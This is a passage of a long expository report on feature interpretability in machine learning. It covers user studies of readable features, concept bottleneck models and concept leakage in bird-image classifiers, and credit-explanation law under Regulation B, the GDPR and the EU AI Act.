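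In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think seeing the weights overloaded people, so they overlooked the unusual apartment. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight features with their weights had the most to look at and also did worst at predicting the model's output.

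Readable features can still help people catch errors. The researchers designed the trick apartment by reading the weights. One of the later examples had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, so the bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the predicted price and the floor area only $350,000. Anyone who understands these features can see that this is absurd if they look. The participants had the same information as the researchers, but they were estimating a series of prices for a flat fee and may not have looked.

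The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought this was an error. If so, this is another case of a feature with a readable name but an unreliable weight, and it confused people using the model.

### Recognising a feature and finding it useful

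Image features don't need names, because people can look at them. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided 300 images into patches and had online workers pick those that matter for recognising the object. The researchers also ranked the patches by their importance to several neural networks, using a method based on Shapley values. Workers then saw an image one patch at a time, in an order chosen by either people or a network, and tried to name the object. The study used 377 workers and more than 7,000 small tasks.

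The patches people chose were not always the most helpful ones, even to other people. For a picture of women in kimonos, people picked patches of the kimono, while the networks also picked faces and hands. Some networks did better than the human selection "in 25% more images". Zhang and colleagues think people rely on an object's surroundings more than they realise, and so leave them out when choosing patches.

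This result is a reason for caution about letting people decide which features are relevant. A doctor or loan officer who reviews a list of features will tend to approve the ones they believe they use, which may not be the ones that help them. However, every patch in the study was a piece of a photograph that anyone could look at. The networks chose better among recognisable features, which is little evidence about features that nobody can recognise.

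The explanations people prefer can also differ from the ones that help them most. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a way of cutting images into shapes for explanations and compares it with existing methods in a study of 43 people. When participants saw only the parts of an image that an explanation left visible, they named the object correctly 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older method that highlights pixels. They chose the new method's explanation as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in only 15.2%. Grad-CAM was therefore the least popular of the three methods compared but the most useful for this task, by a small margin. These results don't show whether participants understood the network.

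*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests whether people can recognise a learned feature that has no name. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. People look at several examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and try to pick out the one that doesn't. Across 56 features, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with the examples that activated the feature most strongly.

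This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether a feature is known. A person who can find the intruder has noticed something that the other examples share, though they may be unable to say what it is, and the test doesn't rely on a label that might be wrong. The drop from 78% to 65% is also a problem for naming such features, because a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

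### What professionals asked for

Zytek and colleagues found that confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model in all five of the projects behind their taxonomy. In the most detailed project, on child welfare, they worked for a year with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers added explanations showing how much each feature had contributed to the score.

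The model was the weighted sum with more than 400 features, which people had made by hand and described in English. Both the type of model and its features were readable by the usual standards, but most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the type of model or the explanations. The complaints were of at least two kinds, which call for different remedies.

Some of the problems were with wording. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", a phrasing produced by one-hot encoding. Screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to a statement that the child has siblings, marked false. They also thought about age in stages such as infant, toddler and teenager. A developer can fix all of these problems in the display without changing the model.

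Other complaints were about relevance. Screeners didn't see what food aid had to do with abuse, and one expert noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the predicted risk considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". Rewording the feature wouldn't help, because the expert already understood it. The link may be a real pattern with an odd cause, like asthma in the pneumonia model, or an accident of how offices fill in their forms. If the feature had been labelled with a code such as x217, the expert wouldn't have complained, and the model would have seemed less confusing than it was.

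Security analysts who used a model to look for infected computers wanted to go back to the raw data. These computers find their attacker by trying long lists of generated web addresses, one of which the attacker has registered. The model used summaries such as the number of failed address lookups and how random the addresses looked. After an alert, an analyst has to investigate the actual addresses, so the relevant lines of the log were more useful than any summary. The developers found it difficult to pick out those lines from everything the computer had looked up.

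Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, similarly wanted to see the signal behind a model's features. They used models that predict five types of complication after heart surgery from features such as a patient's average heart rate. The clinicians all understood this feature, but it left out information they needed. An average of 80 can mean a steady 80, or half the time at 50 and half at 110, and a doctor would treat these patients very differently.

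People who run online courses wanted a single number for participation, as long as they could see what went into it. In another project, six satellite experts looked for anomalies in sensor readings. The software filled gaps in the data with artificial values that looked just like measurements. This had caused confusion, and the experts asked for the filled gaps to be marked.

No single way of making features clear would have satisfied all five groups. Aggregation helped the course staff but hindered the clinicians. Their different tasks seem to explain this. A clinician decides about one patient and is used to reading the signal, while someone redesigning a course needs to compare hundreds of students and has no use for a record of every click.

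### Following a model and judging it

According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), researchers most commonly measure interpretability by whether people can predict a model's behaviour in new circumstances. This measure is convenient because every question has a right answer, but it favours tasks in which the meaning of the inputs hardly matters. Sokol and Vogt distinguish procedural reasoning, where people use only what the system gives them, from creative reasoning, where they have to bring in their own knowledge. Slack's worksheets and Lage's alien tasks test procedural reasoning and deliberately exclude creative reasoning. The expert who doubted the missing dates of birth was using creative reasoning.

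The two kinds of study therefore conflict less than they seem to. People can often follow a short rule even when its inputs mean nothing to them. Professionals such as screeners can be confused by a simple sum of readable inputs, because they are trying to decide whether to believe the score. Most of the experiments did not measure whether people caught mistakes, and the main exception is the work of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

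Both kinds of evidence have serious gaps. The experiments mostly used paid volunteers on tasks with no consequences. Lage and colleagues dropped more than half of their recruits, so their results describe people who were able and willing to follow rules. A screener has years of experience and makes decisions that affect a real child, and might be more careful than a volunteer or more stubborn.

The people who built the tools in the field projects also reported on them. They ran user studies, including one of the satellite tool with the six experts and another with 25 members of the public who looked at share prices. But their account of the five projects describes no comparison group that used the same model with clearer features. Some of the confusion over the child welfare model may have come from the number of features. The reports also describe what professionals asked for but don't show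 whether getting it improved their decisions. The popularity of the new image explanations in the MorphoSHAP study is a reason not to assume that giving people what they want helps them make better decisions.

None of the controlled experiments with models isolates the thing that separates the two printings of the loan score:

| Experiment | Could people tell what the inputs were? | What varied |
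|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | No | Type of model, number of inputs |
| Lage and colleagues | Yes, but not why they mattered | Length and structure of the rules |
| Keller and colleagues | Yes | Layout of the rule |
| Bell and colleagues | Yes | Type of model, explanations |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | Number of features, visible weights |

In each row, the answer in the middle column is the same for every participant. The difference between Slack's 64% for logistic regression and a score from one of the other experiments does not isolate the effect of names, because the tasks, models and people also differ.

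The apartment experiments would be easy to adapt. One group would see "bedrooms: 1, bathrooms: 3" and the other "x1: 1, x2: 3", with the same weights and predictions. Both groups would probably calculate the model's price about equally well. The group without names should be much worse at rejecting the price of the trick apartment, although someone who had seen enough examples might notice that x2 is rarely larger than x1 and suspect that the case was unusual. They still wouldn't know that the apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, or which way to correct the price.

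## What restricting a model to understandable features does to accuracy

Renaming the columns of the apartment model wouldn't change its predicted prices, but restricting a model to features that people understand can reduce its accuracy, because the developer may have to drop or replace columns that predict well. In the comparisons below, the loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points, depending on the data and on how strictly someone checks that the features mean what their names suggest.

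### Vital signs in a children's hospital

*Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) provides an early comparison. It used records of 10,401 stays in the intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had. The raw data were 13 familiar measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, arranged by the hour.

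They trained some models on these hourly readings and others on hand-engineered summaries. For each measurement and each of four stretches of the stay, they calculated 12 summaries of the values, such as the highest reading and the slope over time. They added eight features about the pattern of missing readings, which makes 1,040 features in all. These are the best AUCs for ranking correct diagnoses above incorrect ones:

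| Inputs | Logistic regression | Ordinary neural network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly readings | 0.824 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| Engineered summaries | 0.847 | 0.867 | Not tried |

(Ranking the common diagnoses first for every child already gets 0.713.)

The engineered features closed about half of the gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network, so "approached" slightly overstates how close the linear model came. The comparison also favours the network, which used data from the whole stay, while the logistic regression on hourly readings used at most 36 hours of it.

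Most of the improvement didn't require obscure features. Logistic regression reached 0.840 with only summaries of the values, such as "highest heart rate in the first 12 hours", which a doctor would recognise. The features about missing readings are harder to understand, such as the standard deviation of a marker for missing values, which is greatest when half of the readings are missing.

These features also carry a surprising amount of information. A logistic regression that used only the patterns of missing readings scored 0.819. Staff measure things more often when they are worried about a child, so the model relied partly on the staff's judgement. Lipton and colleagues warn that such a model could change how hospitals treat patients and so invalidate its own predictions.

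### An "almost negligible" loss in child welfare

The most encouraging result for readable features comes from MIT's news article on the feature taxonomy. In it, Alexandra Zytek says her team retrained the child welfare model using only features that met its definitions of interpretability, and "the performance decrease was almost negligible". The article gives no number for the decrease, and neither the taxonomy paper nor *Sibyl*, the earlier paper on the project by Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), reports the result.

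The remark is still easy to believe, because the model in *Sibyl* could lose a few features with very little effect on accuracy. It had 461 features, many with weights at or near zero. Some repeated each other, since the model had the child's age and also a yes/no feature for each age group. Some of the team's criteria also concern only wording, and rewording a feature doesn't reduce accuracy.

Without a list of what the team removed, though, nobody can tell whether the retrained model lost anything useful. The effect of removing a duplicate age column is little guide to the effect of removing the missing dates of birth that puzzled one expert.

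Zytek and colleagues are more cautious in the taxonomy paper than in the interview. They warn that requiring interpretable features may reduce performance, and that a model limited to features people find meaningful can't discover patterns nobody expected. But they also think some readable features can help a model. For example, a developer who has to divide a forest's elevations into ranges could use ecological zones, such as foothills and subalpine, instead of equal ranges, such as 2,525 to 3,192 metres.

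### Rudin's argument and its condition

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability have to conflict. One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid from trouble tickets, inspections and accounting records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results made a bigger difference, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The team's most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features.

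Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin writes that a list of three rules predicts re-arrest just as accurately. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. (She describes the list as using only age and past crimes, but the first rule also uses sex.)

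A short list of features also leads to fewer data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin's claim depends heavily on the data being structured, "with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features". Given such features, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. She compares models with the features held fixed, so the result doesn't show what it takes to find meaningful features, or whether a given task has any that are good enough.

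The hospital data are a fair test of Rudin's claim for sensor readings, and they support it only partly. Even on the same engineered features, the ordinary neural network scored higher than logistic regression, 0.867 to 0.847. Rudin could reply that more rounds of work on the features would have narrowed this gap, and she says only that her claim "often" holds.

In another test, on Nubank's transaction histories, adding learned features to the bank's handmade ones produced a gain that would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. The difference is small by most standards, but the bank thought it was worth having.

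Text easily meets the requirement for understandable features in principle, because words have meanings. But as the newsgroup classifier showed, familiar features don't guarantee that a model uses them sensibly.

Images are the hardest case because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's argument applies only after someone has built meaningful features from the pixels. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into deep learning models without losing accuracy.

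### How a concept bottleneck works

One way to restrict a model to understandable features is a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. To build one that identifies bird species, people first label the training photos with concepts, such as whether the beak is curved or the wing is red. A network then learns to give each new photo a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A second model, often a weighted sum, learns to predict the species from those scores alone.

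Suppose there are two species with curved beaks, one with red wings and one without, and the second model uses these rules:

red-winged species = curved beak + red wing

plain-winged species = curved beak + (1 − red wing)

A photo with scores of 0.9 for the curved beak and 0.2 for the red wing gets a total of 1.1 for the first species and 1.7 for the second, so the model picks the second, which has plain wings. If a birdwatcher sees that the wing is red but in shadow and changes the 0.2 to 1, the totals become 1.9 and 0.9, and the model picks the first species instead. The two main attractions of the design are that people can correct the model in this way and can read why it made its choice.

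The standard test is CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) retrained the 2020 design, which identified the species correctly in 72.6% of photos. Label-Free CBM and LaBo, two 2023 methods that take their concepts from language models, reported 74.3% and 81.0%. The best result in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) is 86.7%.

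These figures look like steady progress for readable features. Whether they are depends on what the concept scores contain.

### Concepts from a language model

Labelling thousands of photos by hand is expensive, so recent methods automate it. A developer asks a language model to list the visible attributes of each class. A vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, then scores how well each attribute matches each photo. A small network learns to reproduce these scores from an image network's internal numbers, and a weighted sum of the scores predicts the class.

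Tapli and colleagues compared this with a weighted sum of the image network's internal numbers themselves. That comparison suits the question of this report very well, because the final rule has the same form in both cases and only the features differ. These are the percentages of correct answers on ImageNet100, a set of photos from 100 categories, with concepts that GPT-3 proposed:

| Image network | Unnamed internal numbers | Concepts scored by SAIL | Concepts scored by SigLIP |
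|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.3 | 85.6 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Franca | 94.1 | 88.4 | 93.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6 | 93.6 | 96.1 |

With the same ResNet, the named concepts lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the vision-language model SAIL scored them and by 1.2 points when another such model, SigLIP, did. With SigLIP and the strongest image network, the drop was only 0.4 points. Accuracy fell much more on Places365, a set of scene photos, where it went from 47.3% to 35.4% with ResNet and SAIL, a relative loss of a quarter.

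Other work from 2026 reports no loss of accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that finds concepts without manual labels and matches or beats the black-box model it learns from on six image datasets. On three of them, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer.

None of these figures shows that people understand the concepts. Tapli and colleagues, who built the system, looked at the five most important concepts for some randomly chosen classes and found that the concepts matched the classes well. This checked the concepts' names but didn't test whether "curved beak" gets a high score because of the beak.

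### Roman law as a way to classify photos

Tapli and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. A common type of concept bottleneck still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 photos correctly, which is a reason to be wary of trusting the concept names.

The reason is simple algebra. Suppose the image network describes a photo with two numbers, e1 and e2, and the two concept scores are weighted sums of them:

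curved beak = e1 + e2

red wing = e1 − e2

If the final rule is 3 × (curved beak) − (red wing), it equals 2·e1 + 4·e2. Now take two nonsense concepts:

yeoxs = 2·e1

jurisprudentes = e2

The rule yeoxs + 4 × jurisprudentes also equals 2·e1 + 4·e2. With enough different concepts, training can produce any weighted sum of the internal numbers, whatever the concepts are called. This is the same substitution as with principal components, except that the original features here have no names, so it turns a rule written in readable words into one written in unreadable numbers.

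To fix this, Tapli and colleagues add a step that turns negative numbers into zeros while the network calculates the concept scores. The calculation then no longer reduces to a single weighted sum, and using random strings as concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. This is an improvement, but the model still reaches about 60% accuracy with meaningless concepts, compared with 1% for guessing.

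Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. For each photo, they take the 100 concepts that match best and measure how evenly the match is spread over them. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, and a lower value means that a few concepts stand out. The GPT-3 list for ImageNet100 gets 3.66 and Roman law gets 4.50. On the bird photos, however, the difference is worryingly small: attributes chosen by people get 4.31 and Roman law gets 4.49. The measure also depends on the vision-language model, and Tapli and colleagues say no single threshold works for all such models.

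### Concept leakage

The general name for this problem is concept leakage. A concept's score leaks if it carries information beyond what the concept's name says. Here is an invented case with three species and a single concept:

| Species | Is the beak curved? | Score for "curved beak" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | No | 0.1 | 0 |

By the usual measure, the concept predictor is perfect, since every score is on the correct side of 0.5. The second model can also be perfect if it answers A for scores above 0.8, B for scores between 0.4 and 0.8, and C for scores below 0.4. But A and B both have curved beaks, so the difference between A's score of 0.9 and B's score of 0.7 must come from something else in the photo, perhaps the colour of the head. With rounded scores, the second model has to guess between A and B, and its accuracy on equal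 numbers of each species drops to two thirds.

Leakage also undermines corrections. If a birdwatcher looks at a bird of species B, confirms that its beak is curved and changes the 0.7 to 1, the model's prediction changes from B, which was correct, to A.

Rounding often isn't enough to fix the problem. Koh and colleagues gave all photos of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If a species usually has red legs, its photos are labelled "red legs" even when the legs are hidden behind a branch. A network can therefore recognise the species by any means and get every concept right by giving that species' list of 112 yes/no answers, which still identifies the species after rounding.

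### Tracing where the accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of this happens on the bird photos. They first predicted the species from human annotators' answers about each photo, without using the images. Their best model got 37.5% right. A network could do better with these concepts, because only one online worker labelled each photo, and the network might detect shades of red that a yes/no answer leaves out. But 37.5% is about half of the 72.6% that the concept bottleneck achieved, supposedly by using the same concepts.

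The concept scores also looked too high. The labels for each species agree with the annotators' answers for individual photos only about 82% of the time, so a network that detected only what each photo shows should agree with the species labels at about the same rate. The concept bottleneck agreed with them 94.8% of the time, which it could only do by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photo.

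Some models base their predictions on more than the scores they display. A concept embedding model shows the user one score per concept but passes a longer list of numbers to the part that picks the species. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the displayed scores alone, accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 76.9% for the full model. The gap widened to 15 percentage points when they trained the model on the annotators' answers for individual photos.

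They then tried to stop the leakage by changing the design. The most effective change was to calculate each concept score from a single small patch of the photo:

| What each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photo | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

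With patches of 33 pixels, species accuracy is close to what the human answers support. Some of the 29 points lost probably came from legitimate evidence, since a small patch can't show the shape of a whole bird. Changing the network may also have altered more than the patch size. Training the concept scores to also help pick the species, a common practice, raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

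Even with small patches, a concept's score often didn't come from the part of the bird the concept described. Saralajew and colleagues checked which patch produced the highest score for each concept. With the species labels, that patch was near the correct part of the bird for 80% of the concepts about the head but only 18% of those about the body. The model was mostly using the head, which is a good clue to the species, to predict features of the wings and tail. Training on the labels for individual photos changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

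In another test, blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the part clearly mattered to the prediction even though the score barely reflected its loss.

A feature like "red wing" isn't known by this report's definition, because anyone asked what it refers to would wrongly say the wing.

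Some leakage may be acceptable. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need extra information to be accurate, as long as that information stays in its proper place. They want developers to find out where a gain in accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts, but they don't ask them to remove every gain that comes from leakage.

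The extra information may also be less useful than it looks. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on artificial tasks, including one with pictures of robots where the list of concepts leaves out foot shape. A concept embedding model recorded the foot shape of new types of robot in its hidden numbers, but in a form that the rest of the model, trained on other types, couldn't use. On the same benchmark, correcting concepts usually raised accuracy when the list was complete or came from a discovery procedure, but could make predictions worse when the list was generated automatically.

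A lender that let a language model propose its features would risk using scores that don't measure what their names describe. The model might suggest "signs of job loss" and "irregular spending", and the lender might train a network to score both from bank transactions. An applicant could dispute a claim that they had lost their job. But if the job-loss score actually depended on the neighbourhood where they shop, proving that they still had the job might not help them.

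### When the cost is small and when it is large

Restricting a model to understandable features lowers accuracy only a little when those features already contain most of the information the task needs. That is likely when experts have spent years working on the features, as in New York, or when the model has hundreds of overlapping columns, as in child welfare. Accuracy drops more when the useful information has no agreed names, which is common in photos and long series of readings.

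For images, the loss in accuracy also depends on what counts as a readable feature. The best systems lose less than a percentage point when a feature only needs a plausible name. The bird experiments suggest a much larger loss when a feature's score has to come from the thing it names, and even the strictest model in those experiments didn't fully meet that standard.

A comparison of this kind can show that the readable features someone tried did worse, but it can't prove that the task needs opaque features, because someone else might think of better readable ones. Finding them also takes time and expertise, which accuracy scores don't measure.

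Measuring accuracy on past cases can also make restricting a model to understandable features look more harmful than it is. For example, removing asthma from the pneumonia model would probably lower its accuracy on old records but make it safer to use.

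## Models whose features are withheld, in practice and in law

Nobody could be sure what a score for "red wing" measured in the bird experiments, but with some other models, someone knows what every feature means and keeps it secret. Lenders and card companies can have good reasons for this secrecy, though the law limits how much they can withhold.

### A fraud detector with 28 unnamed inputs

The widely used *creditcard* dataset (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) contains 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Only two of its 30 features are identified: the amount, and the number of seconds since the first payment in the file. The other 28, V1 to V28, are principal components. The researchers write that they cannot provide the original features or more background because of confidentiality.

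The page that hosts the file also lists results for some simple models. A decision tree scored 0.83 on kappa, which measures how well predictions match the truth beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A tree that flagged 400 of the 492 frauds and 70 honest payments would score about the same. A tree with a single question scored 0.45. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a model that labels every payment honest is right 99.83% of the time.

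With an invented threshold, a one-question tree might look like this:

flag the payment if V14 < −5

Anyone with the file can run this rule, confirm its answers and count its mistakes without knowing what its inputs mean. They can also check whether it misses small frauds more often than large ones, or does worse on the second day than on the first.

Outsiders can't tell whether the component V14 draws on the cardholder's age or nationality. Each component mixes the original features, so such a trait could be spread over many of the 28, and dropping one wouldn't remove it. The file also doesn't record which group a cardholder belongs to, so outsiders can't check whether false alarms affect some groups more than others.

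Outsiders also can't judge whether the rule makes sense or how long it will keep working. Suppose V14 is low mainly for payments to one online shop that thieves used that September. The tree would do very well on these two days and fail as soon as the thieves switched to another shop. A fraud investigator who knew what V14 meant might see this at once. Without the weights that define the components, outsiders can't convert V14 back into the original features or calculate it for a new payment.

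In 2021 the ULB Machine Learning Group, which had worked on the data with the payments company Worldline, announced a simulator that produces artificial transactions. These put nobody's privacy at risk, but a tree trained on them shows only how well it detects the kinds of fraud that the simulator's designers thought to include.

### What American lenders have to tell applicants

Traditional credit scoring uses named features. A scorecard divides each feature into ranges, or bins, and awards points for each bin. According to Lipton, FICO's features include binned values for average account age, debt ratio and number of late payments. A lender might give 50 points for no late payments in the past year, 15 for one or two, and none for more.

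Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires American lenders to state the specific, principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. Under the wording reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough for a lender to say that the decision followed its internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender must tell them so, even if they can't see what a car has to do with credit.

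Under Regulation B, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. A refusal letter can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. Because the letter names factors without giving the formula, it is almost the opposite of the anonymous loan score, which has a formula with unnamed features.

The lender also has some choice over which reasons to give. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a passing score of 90:

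| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Age of car | 10 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 45 | 92 | 118 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is furthest behind on late payments (20 points) and the age of the car (17). Compared with all applicants, the largest gaps are in length of residence (30) and late payments (25). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send either of two letters about the same decision, depending on which comparison it uses. The commentary doesn't set the number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

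The commentary doesn't explicitly require features to be understandable. But "x2" doesn't describe anything, so a lender using the anonymous score would have to look up what x2 is before writing the letter. A lender using learned features may have nothing to look up. It could argue that the factors it considered were the customer's transactions, and name the kind of payment that lowered the score most, but it is debatable whether that would accurately describe what the model scored.

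### The federal guidance that is left

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered the reasons lenders must give when they base credit decisions on complex algorithms. A later circular covered the proper use of sample forms for those reasons. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

The duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, not from those circulars, and the commentary makes no exception for complicated models. Lenders still have the duty, but they no longer have the agency's account of how it applies to such models.

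Bank supervisors are filling part of the gap. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reported in September that state regulators were showing banks how examiners may assess their AI. In November, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The article also covers a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A regulator could hardly suspect these features if they didn't have clear names.

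Other parts of Regulation B changed on 21 July, when CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect. The changes concern disparate impact, meaning practices that hurt a protected group more than others even if nobody intended it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the rule removes the "effects test" for such practices and provides that the Act does not cover them. Two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them.

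This change could make feature names more important. An outsider can measure disparate impact using only the lender's decisions and the applicants' groups, even if every feature is anonymous. But to show that a lender scored sex directly, the outsider has to know that a column such as X2 in the Taiwanese file records sex. If the new rule survives in court, people who suspect discrimination under this Act will depend more on this second kind of evidence.

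Colorado will require more disclosure from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). That data may not include all the features, though, because a bank with a system like Nubank's could hand over every transaction without telling the customer anything about the 517th number.

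### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Europe, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. The most relevant judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which did little to explain the refusal.

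An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she was entitled to much more:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

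The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list, but it held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation is, the explanation has to let the person understand which of their personal data the system used and how.

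The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is easy for the loan score. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.1, it could tell the applicant who scored 0.3 that they would have been accepted with one late payment instead of two, or with an income of 50,000 instead of 40,000. For the anonymous score, it could tell the applicant only that x2 should have been 1.

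The Court's suggestion is about personal data, however, which aren't always the model's features. A bank could tell a customer in a letter that they would have got the loan without the casino payments, even if nobody knew what the model's learned features stood for. The national court hearing the case might still decide that the letter doesn't explain the principles the bank applied, since the Court of Justice left that assessment to it.

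Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal such a secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

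### The AI Act and its moving dates

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right applies even if a human made the final decision.

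It is not entirely clear when this right will start to matter. *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. Credit scoring is among the postponed uses, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
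|---|---|---|
| Article 77 | Access to documentation for authorities that protect fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explanations for people affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | Classification of high-risk systems and most duties of their providers and users | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

So applicants' right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems formally takes effect more than a year before the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that the right has no effect until then. The GDPR, however, already applies to automated credit decisions.

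### Reasons to keep features secret

Privacy is the most obvious reason to withhold features, but it is a much weaker reason to hide their names than their original values. If the card-fraud file listed the shop, minute and amount of each payment, someone who had stood behind a cardholder in the queue might be able to identify that person's row. A lender, however, can reveal that its model counts late payments without revealing who paid late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues don't explain whether they were protecting the cardholders' confidentiality or the company's.

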